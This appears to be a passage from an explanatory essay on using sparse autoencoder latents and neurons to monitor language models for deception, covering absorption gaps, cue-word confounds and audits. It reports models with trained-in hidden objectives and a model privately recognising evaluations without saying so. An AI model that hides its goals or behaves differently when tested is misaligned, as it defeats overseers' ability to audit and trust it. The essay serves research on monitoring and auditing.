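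With an L1 penalty of λ, the best code reduces every activity by λ/2 and sets any activity smaller than λ/2 to zero. As an invented example, let a = 1, b = 1, n = 100 and λ = 0.5. The cue's activity falls from 1 to 0.75. The rest has about the same length as the cue, but its typical strength along any one direction is 0.1, so nearly all of it falls below the cut-off of 0.25. By Ma and colleagues' formula, at most 1.4 percent of its squared length remains.

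TopK has a similar bias. With k = 2, it would almost always keep the cue and the strongest of the other 100 directions. In a separate calculation for the same example, that direction holds on average only about 8 percent of the total squared length of those 100 directions. Ma and colleagues prove that TopK keeps a smaller share as the behaviour spreads over more directions.

Ma and colleagues distinguish this effect from absorption. The concepts don't have to be nested, and the problem arises even with a perfect dictionary, because sparsity favors keeping one strong activity over many weak ones. Deception might also be represented by many weak activities, in which case a latent that seems to detect it may actually detect a cue such as "pretend" or "secretly".

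Ma and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing activations on reasoning text and ordinary web text in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that differed most between the two kinds of text, found the words that activated each latent most strongly, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the latents became significantly more active, including those with only small effects. In the 14 main combinations, 23 to 66 percent showed a large effect.

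They then examined 248 latents that had hardly responded to the inserted words. A language model guessed what each latent detected and wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it. The model also paraphrased reasoning text to stop the latent from firing while keeping the meaning the same. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine detector of reasoning.

This is fairly strong evidence against reading any one of these latents as "reasoning", though the test was strict, allowing up to ten rounds of attempts to fool each latent. A latent with gaps from absorption could also fail the paraphrase test, so the experiment doesn't show that cues caused every failure. Ma and colleagues also explicitly don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents.

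They point to a similar ambiguity in work on refusal. Yeo and colleagues (2025) found that SAE latents can predict and change whether a model refuses a request, but also correlate with particular refusal phrases. A latent that fires on "I'm sorry, but I can't" could help control refusals without representing the model's decision to refuse. Here too, absorption isn't the proposed explanation.

### Discovery needs less recall

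All of these tests start with a concept someone has already chosen. Peng and colleagues argue that gaps do less harm when researchers use SAEs to discover unknown concepts. Once a latent has led researchers to a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. In the monitor example, the deception latent misses 300 cases, but the 700 on which it fires would be enough for researchers to see that deception is worth studying. They would then find the other 300 by labeling the data.

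SAEs have already led to some safety-relevant discoveries. Peng and colleagues describe a study by Movva and colleagues (2025) of the human ratings that developers use to train language models. The SAE latents that best predicted which response people preferred revealed some unwanted patterns, including a preference for toxic responses. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in their own data responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which probably also improved their linear probe.

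Gaps in a latent's activations can still mislead a search for concepts. If several narrower latents have absorbed parts of deception, the search may return "fake test results" and "phishing" as unrelated findings. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a deception latent may be inactive even when the model is lying. This matters in an audit, where people often hope to conclude that a problem is absent.

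Marks thinks discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value. He sees more value in cases where people know what they are looking for but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might say what it believes is correct, or what it believes the user thinks is correct. When the user is right, both give the same answer, so labelling answers as right or wrong doesn't separate them. Absorption would be especially troublesome here, because without labels for the concept, nobody can measure how many examples a latent misses.

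### What recent audits used

In an auditing game, investigators try to find a hidden objective that other researchers have trained into a model. SAE-based methods initially looked impressive in one such game run by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, but Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, also worked well. This weakens the case that the task needed SAEs, although it doesn't show that the SAE latents were wrong.

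Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 read activations in a different way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

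A natural language autoencoder has no latents competing to fire, but in principle its descriptions could have similar gaps. The second model can get the first letter of "short" from the word itself, so a description that mentions the word doesn't need to mention the letter. A description of a fake test report might also leave out "deception" if the second model can infer it. This is a prediction from the training objective, not an experimental result. A person reading the description could often infer the missing concept too, but they couldn't infer it from an SAE latent that doesn't fire.

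Developers have also started to publish figures based on internal readings. In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested had influenced the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Any gaps in the readings would make the 43 percent too low, and readings that reflect a cue rather than awareness could make it too high.

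None of this is good evidence that SAE latents are reliable enough for audits, and the two companies that did much of the early work on them have changed direction. Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that Google DeepMind's team would give less priority to basic SAE research, partly because of the harmful-intent results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team has shifted over the past year from trying to decompose models completely towards monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Gaps matter a great deal for that kind of monitoring, whatever the tool.

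### A return to individual neurons

Some researchers now propose reading the model's own neurons instead of a learned dictionary. This avoids the absorption that SAE training can cause. The idea gained support when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing how a model produces its output.

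Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model from the Qwen family in which a router picks a few experts for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. That test used random text for comparison, so it was easier than telling deceptive text from honest text on the same subject.

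Larger models may be harder to read this way because they leave more neurons to read for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss for each. The selection was cleaner in the largest Gemma 3 model, where 21.5 percent of neurons had to stay active, compared with 37.9 percent in the smallest, but the number per token was about twenty times higher.

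The most direct evidence about safety comes from Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output, without training a detector. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with additional training. So neurons, like SAE latents, seem more useful for exploring a model than for replacing a good classifier.

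Neurons can also split general concepts. Cammarata found that a small image model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models split deception similarly, a monitor for a large model would have to combine many neurons, much as an SAE user has to combine a parent latent with its children. Reading neurons avoids the gaps that training an SAE creates, but it doesn't guarantee that every general concept has its own neuron.

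### Checks before relying on a latent

The most useful check is to measure a latent's recall against a linear probe, separately for each kind of case. For a deception latent, the user takes labelled examples that the probe identifies correctly and counts how often the latent fires on phishing, false identities, fake test results and so on. Even five examples of each kind can reveal a gap. A latent that missed 30 percent of examples at random would miss five in a row only about once in 400 times, so one that misses all five examples of one kind probably has a systematic problem. The probe also needs testing on unfamiliar data, since it may have learned a spurious cue. The check can't reveal gaps for kinds of deception missing from the examples.

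For each missed case, the user can then look for the concept in the other latents by measuring how much each one adds along the probe's direction, as SAEBench's absorption score does. Here are two invented cases in which the original activation has a component of 10 along the probe's direction, and the SAE has no offset:

| Source | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception latent | 0 | 0 |
| Fake test results latent | 8 | 1 |
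| All other latents | 1 | 1 |
| Missing from the reconstruction | 1 | 8 |

Case 1 looks like absorption, and reading the fake test results latent together with the deception latent would recover the concept. Zeroing the fake test results latent would show whether the model uses what it contributes. In case 2, the SAE has lost most of the concept, so no combination of latents can fully restore it. Adding up the contributions of all the latents only gives the probe's reading of the reconstruction, which Smith and colleagues found to be worse than its reading of the original activation. Breaking the reading down by latent can therefore help explain misses, but the probe on the original activation is still the better detector.

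Comparing SAEs with different widths and values of k can reveal inputs that a latent misses, without the need for labels. If a deception latent in a small dictionary fires on an input and its counterpart in a large one doesn't, that input is worth reading. The small dictionary's latent may be the one that's wrong, because hedging can mix related concepts into it. Changing k at a fixed width helps to separate absorption from hedging. In Zhang and colleagues' TopK SAEs, a higher k reduced absorption, but the highest k made the main latents fire too broadly to be useful, so it makes sense to count false alarms as well as misses.

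The last check uses the two tests from the reasoning study to see whether the latent responds to cue words rather than deception. The user adds words such as "pretend" and "secretly" to honest text to see whether the latent fires, then rewrites deceptive text without such cue words to see whether it stops. If it stops, the breakdown by latent can show whether another latent now represents the concept. If none does, but the probe still detects the deception in the original activation, the first latent was probably responding to the words.
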